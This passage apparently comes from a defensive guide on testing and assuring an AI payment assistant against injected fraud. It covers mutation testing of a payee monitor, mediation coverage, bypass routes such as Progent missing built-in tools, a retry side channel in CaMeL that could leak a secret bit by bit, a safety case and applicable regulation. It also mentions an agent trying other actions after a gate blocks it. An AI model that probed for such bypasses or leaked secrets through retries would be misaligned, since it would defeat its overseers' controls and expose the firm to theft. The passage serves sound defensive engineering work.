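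In practice the stream isn't fixed, because an agent may try something else after the gate blocks it. Ray shows that recordings of an agent running without the gate may not be enough to predict how the two will perform together, so the firm has to test the combination. Statistical calibration can limit the rate of missed violations, but sometimes only by blocking everything. It also assumes that later violations resemble those used for calibration, and an attacker can choose ones that don't.

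### Testing the rules and the ways around them

Testing a check with thousands of planted emails is mostly wasted effort if the check doesn't process their wording. Tests of a structural defence should look for mistakes in its rules, actions that bypass it and unsafe behaviour when part of the system fails.

The firm can add bad rules on purpose to see whether the tests detect them. Software engineers call this mutation testing.

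| Deliberate mistake | Test that should expose it |
|---|---|
| One of two payment tools has no rule on payees | A planted account number that the assistant can use with that tool |
| The approval limit is £50,000 instead of £5,000 | A payment of £6,000 |
| Edits to supplier records don't count as changes | A fake notice of new bank details, then a payment the next month |
| An error in the supplier lookup counts as approval | A supplier name that makes the lookup fail |

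If the firm plants 20 such mistakes and its tests expose 15, a clean result gives little assurance against the other five. The firm can add tests until they expose all 20, then ask someone else to invent new mistakes.

The firm can measure bypasses by mediation coverage, the share of real actions that the monitor approved beforehand:

coverage = actions with a matching approval / all actions

The total has to come from the bank's statements and the database's own records, because the monitor's log contains only the actions that passed through the monitor. If 998 of 1,000 payments have a matching approval, coverage is 99.8%, but two payments bypassed the check, and an attacker may be able to use the same route every time. Such routes can be easy to overlook. For example, Shi and colleagues note that Progent does not cover an agent's built-in tools when it runs as a proxy, a separate program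 between the agent and its external tools.

Failure tests should include stopping the monitor in the middle of a payment, disconnecting the database and restoring an old copy of the rules. After each test, the firm should check that no unapproved payment went out and that normal work can resume. The bank's confirmation could also get lost. If the assistant then tries again, the firm may pay the bill twice, unless each order has a reference number that the bank will accept only once.

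Retries can also leak information. Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL retries failed runs, and that a secret can determine whether a policy blocks a run. An attacker who can trigger enough retries could learn the whole secret one bit at a time. A tester should count the retries the runtime allows and check what an outsider can see of each failure.

### A small safety case

A safety case brings such evidence together in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It states a claim, explains why the claim should hold and gives the evidence. Engineers have long written safety cases for railways and nuclear plants.

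The building firm's main claim could be that an outsider who can email the firm cannot make the assistant pay an account that isn't on record, and that losses through permitted payments will stay below £30,000. The £30,000 figure assumes a £10,000 daily limit on total payments and a bookkeeper who checks the bank statement at least every three days. The firm then has to support several smaller claims.

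| Claim | Argument | Evidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every payment passes through the monitor | Only the monitor holds the bank credentials | Review of access rights, mediation coverage | One payment without an approval |
| The monitor blocks every payee that isn't on record | It compares the whole account number with the database | Code review, planted mistakes, benchmark attacks | One payment to an unlisted account |
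| The supplier records are correct | The assistant can't edit them, and two people confirm each change | Access tests, practice runs with fake notices | An unconfirmed change |
| Misuse of permitted payments causes limited losses | The monitor enforces the daily limit | Tests of the limit, benchmark attacks that inflate amounts | Payments above the limit |
| Staff notice a bad payment within three days | They check the bank's records, not the assistant's report | Practice incidents | A test payment that nobody notices |

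Benchmark results support two of these claims in different ways. For the claim about payees, the benchmark tests whether the real system matches its design, and a single successful theft would refute the claim, whatever the average. The design doesn't rule out inflated amounts, so the firm can use the ASR to help estimate how often it might lose money within the daily limit.

Staged release shows whether the rules suit the firm's real invoices. At first, the assistant could prepare payments for the financial controller to make. After a month, it could pay bills of up to £500 by itself, and later bills of up to £5,000. The firm should decide in advance what would justify each step, such as no wrong payees and fewer than one honest invoice in 50 blocked. A month without fraud is weak evidence that the assistant can resist attacks, because capable fraudsters may not have tried. Even if 300 attempts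 had all failed, the true success rate could still be 1%.

The firm uses incident monitoring to find out when the case no longer holds. If the bookkeeper finds an unexplained payment, or another firm reports a theft through the same plug-in, the firm should suspend automatic payments until it has checked the affected claims. It should also review the case whenever it changes the model, adds a tool or gives the assistant a new kind of work. A new model may need only a rerun of the benchmark, because the account check doesn't depend on the model, but after adding a payment tool the firm can no longer assume that every payment passes through the monitor.

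### What current rules ask for

Official rules cover parts of such a case, but they apply mostly to model developers. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft and tampering. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter commit to writing a risk framework and, for each model, a report explaining why they consider the remaining risks acceptable. A building firm that only uses such a model doesn't have these duties.

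NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is also voluntary, but it applies to organisations that use AI as well as those that build it. Organisations that follow it should regularly evaluate their systems for safety risks and show that the remaining risk is within the limits they have set. They should also show that each system can fail safely, and have a way to switch it off. Neither the Code nor the framework specifies an ASR that counts as safe.
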